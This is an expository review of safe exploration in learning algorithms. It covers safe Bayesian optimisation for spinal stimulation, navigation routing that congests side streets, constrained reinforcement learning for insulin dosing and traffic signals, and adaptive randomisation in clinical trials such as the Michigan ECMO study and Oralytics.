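The medical application was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after injury. Therapists must choose which electrodes to use, and poor choices can be painful and set back rehabilitation. The 2015 test used muscle responses recorded from injured rats during 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations. A standard algorithm soon chose configurations below the threshold, while SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set safely.

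In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), Sui, Zhuang and colleagues then used a successor, StageOpt, with a tetraplegic patient trying to regain grip. StageOpt first expands the safe set, then looks for the best action in it. Over ten weeks and 564 trials it chose no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its choices outperformed the physicians' best one.

Even if the 564 trials were independent, the absence of unsafe choices would be compatible with an unsafe-choice rate of up to 0.5% for this patient, and it would not establish a rate for other patients. The algorithm also assumed that the patient's response to stimulation did not change during ten weeks of therapy. If the patient was recovering, that may explain some of the improvement over the physicians' choice.

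*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later clinical experiment in which people were more closely involved. The first 132 trials used typical settings. The algorithm then recommended the settings for 441 of the next 504 trials, choosing only among configurations consistent with clinical experience, and therapists chose the rest. Therapists also supervised every trial. These precautions would have protected the patient even if the mathematical assumptions had been wrong.

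Researchers still disagree about that possibility. SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a limit on how irregular the unknown response can be (a bound on its RKHS norm). *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) argues that nobody can currently derive this limit from realistic prior knowledge. If the limit is too low, the algorithm may take unsafe actions, and if it is too high, exploration stops.

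The number $L$ in the earlier example has a similar effect. If the score can actually fall by 4 per step, the algorithm treats a setting two steps away as safe even though it might score 0. If the designers cautiously assume 6 per step, the algorithm allows only settings within half a step of the starting point, so a stimulator that moves in whole steps can never leave it.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that engineers cannot ensure that such algorithms are safe in practice as long as safety depends on a numerical bound of this kind. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) addresses this with an algorithm that estimates the bound from data, and gives a proof of safety. Engineers no longer have to guess the bound, but the data come from actions already tried, and a response that is smooth there may still drop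 suddenly elsewhere. A fixed limit, such as a maximum current, is a better safeguard than an estimated bound against a harm that must not happen.

### Routes that slow down as more drivers use them

All three methods assume that the result of an action depends only on the action and the facts of the case. On roads, it also depends on how many other drivers are given the same route.

Suppose a side street can handle 10 vehicles a minute and already carries 6. A nearby highway carries 60 vehicles a minute, all using the same navigation service. When the service tries the side street for one highway vehicle in 20, it diverts 3 a minute, the street still has room, and the new route looks excellent. Once the budget allows it, the service starts diverting 10 a minute. The queue grows by 6 vehicles a minute, so after half an hour 180 vehicles are waiting and the last one needs 18 minutes to get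 through. The small trials were accurate only for a street with spare capacity.

This also violates the assumptions behind the other two methods. Delay is nearly flat until the street is full and then climbs steeply, so a straight line fitted to the early trials would predict almost no delay. SafeOpt could work only if engineers set $L$ for the steep part of the curve, which they have not yet observed. The delay also depends on how long the diversion has lasted, so the problem is sequential.

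A service that tries to give each driver the fastest route can worsen traffic by sending many of them along the same one. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) reports simulations of city traffic with routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic became concentrated on fewer roads. In light traffic, the services reduced carbon dioxide emissions. In heavy traffic, they reduced emissions when few drivers used them, but the benefit shrank, disappeared or reversed as adoption rose. A trial with a small share of drivers in heavy traffic would therefore have overestimated the benefit of full release.

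Some of the delay falls on people who have never used the service. More than a third of the vehicles in the example's queue belong to local drivers, whose delays are not included in the reward. In 2017, navigation apps repeatedly sent drivers from congested highways through Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, and residents could not get out of their driveways. A conservative bandit could cause the same problem without exceeding its budget, because the budget counts only the arrivals of the service's users.

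Designers could instead penalize each route for the delay it causes to others. If a shortcut saves one driver two minutes but adds three seconds to each of 60 other journeys, it increases total travel time by one minute. The University of Minnesota's *Real-time marginal cost estimation for eco-routing navigation guidance*, a project that began in July 2025, applies this principle to fuel and emissions. In theory, this finds the best routes for the network as a whole, but only if the estimates of each route's effect on other traffic are correct. These effects are hard to calculate, so the project uses an approximation and tests it in simulation. A fixed cap on the number of vehicles diverted along each residential street would be cruder, but it would protect residents even when the estimates are wrong.

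### Conditions that change

Wu and colleagues' main guarantee assumes that each action's mean reward stays the same over time. If the 400 trials in the table all came from the summer, the lower bound of 74% would be weak evidence about the same road in winter.

They also analyse a version in which the rewards of the alternatives can change in any way. Its guarantee is much weaker, because the term that the budget adds to the bound grows with $1/(\alpha\mu_0)^2$, which is 625 in the routing example, instead of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is 25. This version still assumes that the baseline's reward is constant, but in practice the usual route gets slower during roadworks and faster when the service diverts other drivers away from it.

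Discarding old results is a simpler remedy, but it makes the learner permanently more cautious. If the service keeps only the latest 100 trials, its lower bound on the on-time rate stays at about 61% for a route that is on time 90% of the time. The service would then need to use the old route nearly four times for each use of the new one, so the new route, though better, could never carry much more than a fifth of the trips.

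### Learned routing in Google Maps

The best-documented learned routing system does not explore, because its policy is frozen after training. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes the policy, which Google trained on past trips and applied in its navigation service. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, in this case a score for each road segment that would make the routes drivers took look like good choices. Google calculates these scores in advance and stores them, and an ordinary search program then finds the route with the best total.

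The training and test data covered about 120 million trips over two weeks. The share of car routes that exactly matched the one the driver took rose from about 43% to 50%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, the relative improvement was 24.1%. These figures measure agreement with drivers, not travel time or safety. All the trips came from people navigating with Google Maps, and many were presumably following its suggestions, so part of the agreement may reflect what the app already recommended.

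A model that learns from drivers' behaviour can correct map errors. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate was never closed, and the model learned from drivers that the road was usable. The same process could teach it to favour a residential street that too many drivers already use as a shortcut, because the trip data do not include residents' objections.

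Google has also experimented on live traffic. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in ten US cities. The researchers chose about 100 congested road segments in each city and penalized them in the routing software, which then preferred alternatives with similar travel times and road types. The penalty applied to the whole city on some days and was off on others. Switching the whole city at once suits traffic because diversions also affect drivers who keep their usual route. The trial was still exploration on the public, although it compared two fixed settings and so was not a bandit.

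The software altered under 2% of trips. Median speeds rose by about 2% on the targeted segments and by about 0.35% across all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic. In Atlanta, vehicles spread from the central highway to more roads, mostly on the edge of the region. Traffic could still have slowed on some of these roads despite the average gain, and the announcement does not cover crashes or effects on residents.

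Neither Google publication gives a numerical limit on exploration. The verbal limit, "similar travel times", applies to the drivers whom the software diverts, not to people on the roads that receive them. The 2% figure is the wrong one to compare with a conservative bandit's budget, because on treatment days the change affected everyone using those roads. If Google had known nothing about the effects, a 5% budget would have allowed one treatment day in 20.

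Alternating treatment and ordinary days meets the 76% condition from the earlier example only if the on-time rate on treatment days is certain to be at least 72%. That is plausible because the routes change so little. A published maximum for the extra minutes per diverted trip and the extra vehicles per street would let a city check this.

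## Safety constraints during exploration in sequential control

In sequential control, the harm from an action may appear many steps later and depend on what the policy does in between, whereas a bandit algorithm can evaluate a route as soon as the driver arrives. For example, insulin takes time to act, so a controller may stack doses while the blood sugar reading is still high. Each dose is harmless alone, but together they can drive blood sugar dangerously low hours later. A learner exploring in this setting has to limit harm that it has not yet observed.

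### A limit on expected cost

Researchers usually state this problem as a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward $r_t$, each step has a cost $c_t$ that measures harm, and designers set a limit $d$ on its expected total:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d$$

For insulin, the cost could be 1 for every five-minute step with low blood sugar. Designers then decide how much harm to accept. They don't have to guess how many reward points one harm is worth, as Festor and colleagues did with their 30-point penalty. The size of the penalty can matter a great deal. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with fixed penalties for leaving a safe area. With a penalty of 1, the robot accumulated very high costs,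 and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

A low discount factor reduces the weight given to delayed harm, just as it reduces the weight given to a slowly building queue. Low blood sugar two hours after a dose is 24 five-minute steps away, so at $\gamma=0.9$ it has only 8% of the weight of immediate harm. A policy could therefore meet a limit on discounted harm mainly by postponing the harm.

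### Lagrangian training

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) describes the Lagrangian approach as the most common way to solve such problems. It turns the limit into a penalty whose size, the multiplier $\lambda$, changes during training. The policy maximises $J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_c(\pi)-d)$, where $J_r$ is the expected reward, and after each update of the policy the algorithm adjusts the multiplier:

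$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big)$$

The penalty grows when the policy exceeds the limit and shrinks when it stays below the limit. The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the penalty changes.

The method overshoots because the multiplier responds only to past violations. Suppose the limit is 25, $\alpha$ is 0.01, and the policy has found a rewarding but hazardous shortcut with a cost of 75. The multiplier starts at zero and grows by 0.5 per update. If the shortcut stops being worthwhile at a multiplier of 5, the policy incurs three times the permitted cost for ten updates. If it then needs five more updates to change its behaviour, the multiplier reaches 7.5. Once the cost has dropped to 15, the multiplier falls by only 0.1 per update, so the policy is too cautious for 25 updates, after which the shortcut becomes attractive again.

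Achiam and colleagues observed such a spike in cost when their four-legged robot, which had stayed roughly within its limit, learned to run at about update 350. Starting with a multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within the limit but could substantially reduce its reward. A high starting value also gives no lasting protection, because the multiplier may have fallen by the time the policy learns a new hazardous behaviour.

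### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimisation to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. At each update, the algorithm uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of nearby policies, then picks the one with the best predicted reward among those predicted to meet the limit. The predictions are reliable only for similar policies, so the average difference between the old and new action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, may not exceed a small number $\delta$. If the update is solved exactly, the new policy's expected cost satisfies

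$$J_c(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change, over all states, in expected total cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses every action after it.

The bound can be very loose. With $\delta=0.01$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. At $\gamma=0.9$, the permitted excess is about 1.3, out of a possible total of 10. The bound is therefore weakest where harm is most delayed, because those problems need a high discount factor.

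The practical algorithm also relies on approximations that the bound does not cover. If the policy's cost exceeds the limit and no permitted step would bring it back, the next update ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. In their simulations, the cost settled almost exactly at the limit, with much less overshoot than under Lagrangian training. This is good experimental evidence for those simulated robots, but it does not follow from the theorem.

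### Exploring only where a return is assured

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) replaces the limit on average cost with a condition on each state. The learner may explore only within the region of attraction, the set of states from which its current policy can bring the system back to a safe resting point.

To find a region that the system won't leave, the algorithm uses a Lyapunov function $v(x)$, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state with $v(x)\le c$, the system stays in that region and eventually comes to rest. The system's exact dynamics are unknown, so the algorithm fits a statistical model of them and checks that even the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step is lower than the current one.

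The learner uses the same model to decide which experiments are safe. Suppose the region extends to $v=10$ and an untried action would take the system somewhere between 7 and 9. The learner may try it, because the policy can recover from any of those states. If the range were 7 to 12, the learner would have to gather more data first. Among the permitted experiments, it chooses the one with the most uncertain outcome. The region can grow as the model improves.

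The test used a simulated pendulum that a weak motor balances upright. If the pendulum leans too far, the motor can't stop it from falling. The initial model assumed too little mass and no friction, so the first policy was safe only near the upright position. After 50 measurements the safe region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell.

The guarantee depends on an initial safe policy, a well-calibrated model and a known limit on how abruptly the system's behaviour can change. That limit raises the same difficulty as the bound that critics of SafeOpt dispute. The method also checks the safety condition at each point on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a pendulum described by angle and speed needs 10,000 checks, while a system with 14 variables would need $10^{28}$.

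Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid the grid by starting with a cautious backup policy. Before each action, their algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the backup. If the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6, SOOPER takes the action when the estimate is 3 but switches to the backup when it is 5. SOOPER resembles the fallback controllers used as safety guards, but it limits the total cost over the run, and the learner uses the data to improve its model.

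### What an average can hide

All of these limits apply to an expected value. Suppose a dosing policy may cause at most 1 harmful dose per 1,000 patients. It meets this limit if every patient faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, but also if 99% of patients face no risk and the other 1%, perhaps people whose kidneys clear the drug slowly, face a risk of 1 in 10.

One response is to limit *tail risk*, the average cost in the worst few percent of cases, also called conditional value at risk. Another is a *chance constraint*, which limits the probability that a patient's cost exceeds some level. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that combined both with Lagrangian training to reduce violations in extreme scenarios.

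Tail limits are useful when harm varies in severity. For example, an average of 1 minute of severe low blood sugar per patient could mean 1 minute for each of 1,000 patients, or 1,000 minutes for one patient and none for the rest. The average over the worst-off 1% is 1 minute in the first case and 100 minutes in the second. A chance constraint is less sensitive to this difference because it limits how often patients exceed a permitted level, regardless of how far they exceed it.

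Neither detects the concentrated risk in the dosing example, where each patient receives at most one harmful dose.

| Measure | Same risk for everyone | All risk on 1% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful doses per 1,000 patients | 1 | 1 |
| Probability that a randomly chosen patient is harmed | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average harmful doses in the worst 1% of outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Rate of harm in the vulnerable group | 0.1% | 10% |

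Only the last row differs, because the other measures use outcomes without regard to whose they are. Protecting the vulnerable group requires a separate limit for each group $g$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C\mid G=g]\le d_g$$

where $C$ is a patient's total cost. In Lagrangian training, each group can have its own multiplier, which keeps rising until that group's harm is within its limit.

Designers can do this only for groups they have thought of and recorded, and only with enough data. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients from the group without a single harmful dose. If the group makes up 1% of all patients, ordinary recruitment would have to reach about 300,000 people.

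A more general approach gives every state its own multiplier, $\lambda(s)$. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one such method, Feasible Actor Critic, as a remedy for limits on averages over whole runs. Continuous states require infinitely many multipliers, so a neural network has to estimate them. The method can protect patients with poor kidney function only if the state includes kidney function.

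### Meeting a limit on one patient and missing it on others

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested how safety limits carry over between patients. They built their simulator on the UVA–Padova family of diabetes models and compared eight algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation and several Lagrangian methods. For each age group and type of diabetes, they trained each algorithm on one virtual patient and tested the frozen policy on nine others over seven simulated days. The cost function included each dose's predicted effects over the next two hours, to capture stacked insulin.

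The main measure was the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Constrained policy optimisation achieved 87.3% on the training patients and 76.7% on the new ones, while PPO-Lagrangian, a standard Lagrangian method, achieved 85.3% and 75.2%. Seven of the eight algorithms dropped by between 8 and 13 percentage points from the training patients to the new ones. The eighth achieved less than 40% on both groups.

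A shield that predicted each new patient's glucose recovered much of the loss. In type 1 diabetes, it raised PPO-Lagrangian's time in range by 8 percentage points, to 85.6%. A simpler shield with fixed thresholds often made control worse, because large corrections caused low blood sugar, which triggered extra meals and then new corrections.

Developers would normally train on many patients rather than one, but a policy trained on 1,000 patients could fail in the same way for a type of patient that is rare among them. The experiment also measured only the finished policies, so it cannot show how much harm the algorithms did while learning.

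### Safe after training or safe throughout

An online learner acts on real people while it learns, so every intermediate policy must be safe, whereas a policy trained in a simulator and then frozen needs to be safe only once training ends. Most benchmarks report only the final result.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained each method in *CRAX*, a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks, for 500 million steps with a cost limit of 25 per run, and repeated this ten times. For four of the methods, they also measured how far the cost exceeded the limit on average during training.

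In one task, a humanoid robot has to move forward without breaking a speed limit. All four methods met the cost limit at the end of training, but three had exceeded it earlier. P3O, one of the three, exceeded it by an average of more than the limit itself. FOCOPS, the only method that never exceeded the limit, barely learned the task. The absence of violations therefore means little unless the reward is also reported, because a policy that does almost nothing can avoid them too.

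The benchmark also includes a partial remedy for the overshooting multiplier. The ordinary multiplier adds up past violations, while a variant, PPO-PID, also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing. On every task where either PPO-PID or PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit, PPO-PID exceeded it by less.

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, each with a backup policy trained under different physical conditions. SOOPER was the only method whose highest cost during training stayed within the limit on all five. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tyres. Over five repetitions, SOOPER stayed within the limit and roughly doubled the backup policy's reward. However, the simulated costs were generally averages over 128 runs, so single runs could have exceeded the limit. Extending the guarantee to the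 probability of entering particular states remains an open problem.

The algorithm in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) had no safety violations while exploring simulated Mars terrain, and its competitor had one. That difference is too small to rank them. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that violations become much rarer late in training. This is encouraging for the final policy, but the first patients treated by an online learner would bear most of the harm.

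### Constraints on a network of traffic signals

*A Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Traffic Signal Control* (Satheesh and Powell, 2025) applied Lagrangian training to signals in the CityFlow simulator, using traffic data from Hangzhou (16 junctions), Jinan (12) and New York (48). Three constraints limited how long a light could stay green and how often the controller could skip a phase or an individual light. A learned cost estimate updated the Lagrange multiplier, because the signal normally used for this is unreliable early in training.

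The comparison methods, MAPPO, IPPO and QTRAN, used a fixed penalty instead. Averaged over the three cities and three constraints, the new method's reward was 12.6% higher than MAPPO's, 10.3% higher than IPPO's and 13.1% higher than QTRAN's. It also had the fewest violations in almost every case. Drivers' average delay was 14.2% lower than with MAPPO and 16.1% lower than with QTRAN, but only 2.7% lower than with IPPO, which trains each junction independently. In Hangzhou, under the limit on skipped lights, delay was 18% higher than with IPPO.

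The cost is the share of lights in violation, averaged over all junctions. With 12 lights at each of Hangzhou's 16 junctions, a light that never turned green would add only about 0.5 percentage points to the cost. Drivers in that lane could wait indefinitely while the network met its limit. An action mask is better for rules about a single light because it can enforce a maximum green time exactly. An expected-cost limit is more useful for quantities that no single action determines, such as total emissions.

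### Whether to explore only in simulation

The simplest way to protect people during exploration is to do all of it in simulation. At one decision every five minutes, the 500 million steps used in CRAX would take a single patient more than 4,700 years. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) used only virtual patients because experimenting with insulin doses on real ones is too dangerous. According to *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration accepts the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal testing of glucose controllers, but animal tests come before human trials and do not replace them.

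Critics reply that a simulator contains only the hazards its designers included. *SPiDR* (2025) shows mathematically that a policy can meet its limit in simulation but exceed it on the real system, by an amount that depends on how much the simulator and the real system differ. Domain randomisation, which trains a policy on many randomly varied simulators, does not guarantee safety either.

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how different mismatches between simulation and the real street affect traffic-signal controllers. They trained controllers in one simulator and tested them in another that stood in for the street. Every kind of mismatch reduced performance, and a delay of 20 to 60 seconds between the controller's decision and the change of lights reduced it most. Methods that predicted the effect of the delay worked well, but for faulty sensors and different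 driving behaviour, a remedy that helped on one road network could make performance worse on another.

Even this test's design supports the critics. The "real" street was also a simulation, so it contained only mismatches that the researchers had thought of, and they left out pedestrians.

Broad search still belongs in simulation, where a policy can try actions that nobody would permit on a patient or a road. Some hazards will appear only in use. One way to learn about them, as in the race-car experiment, may be to start from a policy trained in simulation and explore with a backup ready to take over. This approach is difficult to transfer to insulin dosing, because the backup has to act before the sensor shows any harm and therefore depends on a prediction. Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress could make such predictions wrong.

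## Learning during care in adaptive trials and health programmes

Randomised trials already involve exploration on patients. A conventional trial assigns each patient to a treatment with a fixed probability, usually one half. Response-adaptive randomisation changes the probability as results come in, so that more patients get the better-performing treatment. Such a trial is a bandit whose actions are treatments. Statisticians have argued about these trials for decades, and much of the argument also applies to health apps that learn from their users.

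### Thompson sampling and the urn

Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, trace the idea to a 1933 paper by Thompson. Under the rule now called Thompson sampling, the chance that the next patient gets treatment A equals the current probability that A is the better treatment:

$$\pi_A=\Pr(p_A>p_B\mid\text{results so far})$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two survival rates. Suppose that before the trial every rate from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. If the first patient on A survives and the first on B dies, the probability that A is better rises to 5/6 (about 83%), and the next patient gets A with that probability. Exploration decreases automatically as evidence for one treatment builds up.

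Another rule, randomised play-the-winner, uses an urn that starts with one ball for each treatment. Staff draw a ball to choose a patient's treatment and then put it back. They add a ball for the same treatment if the patient survives, or for the other treatment if the patient dies.

### Twelve newborns in Michigan

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) supports the heart and lungs by adding oxygen to the blood outside the body. In the early 1980s, doctors in Michigan wanted to test it in a randomised trial on critically ill newborns, but they were already convinced that babies treated conventionally were far more likely to die. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (Pawel and Held, 2025) reports that the doctors chose the play-the-winner rule to ease this dilemma.

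The first baby got ECMO and survived. The second got conventional treatment and died. The next ten all got ECMO and survived, and the doctors stopped the trial. The long run of ECMO assignments was unsurprising. After the first two babies, the urn held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and the chance that the next ten draws would all be ECMO was 3/13, or 23%.

The result, published in 1985, started a dispute over whether a comparison with a single conventionally treated baby counted as a randomised trial. In Pawel and Held's reanalysis, the probability that ECMO is better depends on what one believed beforehand. It is 99% for somebody who was certain that the treatments differ, and 86% for somebody who gave even odds to there being no difference.

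Two further trials followed. The Boston trial of 1989 assigned babies with equal probability until four had died in one group, then gave all later babies the other treatment. According to *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease*, 28 of 29 babies on ECMO survived, compared with six of ten treated conventionally. A British trial in the 1990s kept equal probabilities throughout. Of the 93 babies it assigned to ECMO, 30 died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional treatment. ECMO is now a standard treatment.

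The two later trials assigned 102 more babies to conventional treatment, and 58 of them died. Some doctors would have demanded more evidence however the Michigan trial was designed, but assigning more of its babies to conventional treatment, at greater risk to them, might have prevented some of the later deaths. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) attributes the failure in Michigan to the high variability of the play-the-winner rule. Starting the urn with five balls of each kind would have reduced the effect of the first two babies' results, giving the third a 58% chance of ECMO instead of 75%.

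*Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that both 1980s trials also caused controversy over consent. The researchers randomised babies first and then asked for consent only from parents whose baby was to get ECMO. The other parents did not know that their child's treatment had been chosen at random. The researchers wanted to spare them the distress of learning about a treatment their baby would not get, but these were the families the experiment put at a disadvantage.

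Adaptive randomisation raises a further problem for consent. The chance of getting the better treatment usually rises during the trial, so a patient who can safely wait has a better chance of getting it by enrolling late. Patients who join early should know that their results will benefit later patients.

### Keeping enough patients on each treatment

Robertson and colleagues report that adaptive randomisation was rare for about 20 years after the Michigan trial. Large trials such as I-SPY 2, in breast cancer, and REMAP-CAP, in pneumonia and later COVID-19, have since included Thompson's approach in their designs. The method still has opponents, and Robertson and colleagues quote one statistician who advises "Just Say No" to anybody offered it.

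One objection to adaptive randomisation is that it can assign more patients to the worse treatment when early results favour that treatment by chance. In simulated trials with up to 200 patients, Thall and colleagues found that Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of assigning over 20 more patients to the worse treatment than to the better one. Robertson and colleagues reply that this figure applies to one method in particular settings. Pawel and Held found that when one treatment was much better, adaptive methods often produced fewer such imbalances than equal randomisation.

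When two treatments are equally good, the probabilities under Thompson sampling never settle. They wander between 0 and 1, so a trial may send nearly everyone to one treatment for no reason. Designers have several ways to restrain it. They can start with a *burn-in*, a period of equal randomisation, or set a minimum allocation, for example by keeping every probability between 10% and 90%. They can also damp the probability $p$ that a treatment is better:

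$$\pi=\frac{p^c}{p^c+(1-p)^c}$$

With $c=1$ this is Thompson sampling, and with $c=0$ it is a coin toss. Pawel and Held instead give some prior probability to the hypothesis that the treatments are equally good, and split that hypothesis's probability evenly between the treatments when assigning patients. The table shows the result of each rule on the Michigan data, using the same uniform starting assumption as before.

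| Rule | Chance of ECMO for the third baby | Chance for a thirteenth baby |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 50% |
| Play-the-winner urn | 75% | 93% |
| Thompson sampling | 83% | 99% |
| Thompson sampling kept between 10% and 90% | 83% | 90% |
| Thompson sampling damped with $c=1/2$ | 69% | 90% |
| Even prior odds on "no difference" | 70% | 92% |

A 10% minimum would hardly have helped in the Michigan trial of twelve, since it guarantees only about one conventionally treated baby in ten. It matters more in a trial of several hundred patients. Only a burn-in would have produced a comparison group in Michigan, and that would have meant assigning more babies to the treatment the doctors believed was worse. Pawel and Held found the same general trade-off in simulations, where the rules that treated the most patients successfully tended to give the least reliable estimates and tests.

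### Trends over time

Adaptive randomisation can also make equally good treatments appear to differ. This happens if patients' prospects change during the trial, perhaps because nursing improves or less severely ill people start to enrol. In the invented trial below, A and B were equally good. Their results were level at the halfway point, but a lucky run on A soon afterwards led the allocation rule to give it 80% of the later patients. Meanwhile, survival rose on both treatments.

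| Patients | Survived on A | Survived on B |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | 25 of 50 (50%) | 25 of 50 (50%) |
| Next 100 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| All 200 | 81 of 130 (62%) | 39 of 70 (56%) |

A appears six percentage points better because a larger share of its patients came from the period with higher survival. The error can grow, since a rule that uses the totals will now assign an even larger share of patients to A. If survival had fallen from 70% to 50% instead, A would have looked worse than B.

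The calendar date is a confounder here, like severity in hospital records, but in a trial every patient's date is known. Analysts can therefore remove the bias by comparing patients only with others from the same period. This requires enough patients on both treatments in every period, which is another reason for a minimum allocation. Splitting 100 patients 80–20 gives a comparison about as precise as splitting 64 patients equally, and a 90–10 split is about as precise as splitting 36 equally.

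### Stopping rules and monitoring boards

A trial also needs a rule for when to stop. If researchers test for a difference five times during a trial and stop as soon as the result passes the usual 5% threshold, they have about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between equal treatments. Stopping rules therefore require much stronger evidence in early tests. They can also limit harm directly, as the four-death limit did in Boston.

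*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) works out a stopping rule for a trial like the one in Michigan. If 80% of babies survive with ECMO and 20% without, the trial typically stops after two babies in each group and has an 83% chance of declaring ECMO superior. It can stop so early because its starting assumption about conventional treatment counts as much as data from 20 earlier patients, four of whom survived. In Boston, six of ten conventionally treated babies survived. The rule can save lives if its starting assumption is right, but it can also stop a trial too soon if that assumption is wrong.

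Many trials have a data and safety monitoring board, a group of independent experts who see the interim results and advise on whether to continue. The doctors running the trial normally do not see these results, because a doctor who thinks one treatment is working better may change which patients they enrol. Adaptive randomisation weakens this protection, because staff who notice that nine of the last ten patients got treatment A can guess that A is doing better.

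A board that meets every few months also cannot supervise a program that makes decisions every day. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* that online learners need automated real-time monitoring as well, and they describe how it worked in two trials, including Oralytics, the toothbrushing programme.

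### How Oralytics decides whether to send a prompt

The Oralytics team organised its safeguards around *algorithm fidelity*, which Trella and colleagues define as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to preserve the scientific value of the trial's data. An algorithm that stops sending prompts to some group of people entirely does little harm to participants, but it reduces the data's scientific value because researchers can no longer tell whether prompts would have helped that group.

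The algorithm estimates the *advantage* of a prompt, meaning how much it would raise the reward in the participant's current situation, together with the uncertainty of that estimate. Plain Thompson sampling would send a prompt with a probability equal to the chance that the advantage is positive. Oralytics uses a smoother rule:

$$\pi=\mathbb{E}[\rho(x)],\qquad \rho(x)=L_{\min}+\frac{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}{\left(1+c\,e^{-bx}\right)^{k}}$$

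The average runs over all plausible values $x$ of the advantage, and $b$, $c$ and $k$ set the shape of the curve. Because the curve rises gradually, a small change in the data changes the probability only slightly, so a repeat of the trial should produce similar decisions. The limits $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ keep every probability away from 0 and 1.

If these limits on the probability of sending a prompt were 20% and 80%, someone whom prompts never help would still get about 28 over 140 decisions, and someone who always benefits would miss about 28. That is tolerable for phone notifications, and it lets researchers compare prompting with not prompting in every situation. Unlike a conservative bandit's budget, the limits do not cap the total loss.

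The model changes only once a week, but every morning the software draws up a schedule of prompts for all the days a participant might have left in the programme. It uses current data for the first day and the latest known data for the next two weeks. After that, it makes each decision at random with equal odds. The phone stores the schedule, so the programme keeps running if the connection or the learning software fails.

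### Faults the checks caught, and some they missed

The team sorted possible faults by severity. A red fault harms participants or destroys data, for example by sending far too many prompts. A yellow fault stops the algorithm from learning or from using current data. A green fault only needs to be recorded so that analysts can allow for it later. Red and yellow faults were supposed to trigger immediate alerts to the engineers, but in Oralytics staff checked for red faults by hand because there had been little time to build the software.

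Trella and colleagues list the faults that triggered a fallback during the trial.

| Fault | Participants affected | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Learning software down for two days in November 2023 | 23 | Phones followed the schedule they had stored |
| Learning software down for two days in January 2024 | 24 | Phones followed the schedule they had stored |
| Database could not be read, on three dates | 1, 1 and 5 | Software tossed a coin for each prompt |
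| Data on app use missing, on eight days | 1 each day | Software left the affected records out of its updates |

The engineers found that the trial's growth had caused one failure to get app data. As more people joined, the software exceeded its limit on requests per minute and got empty replies. A test with a few users would not have revealed this problem.

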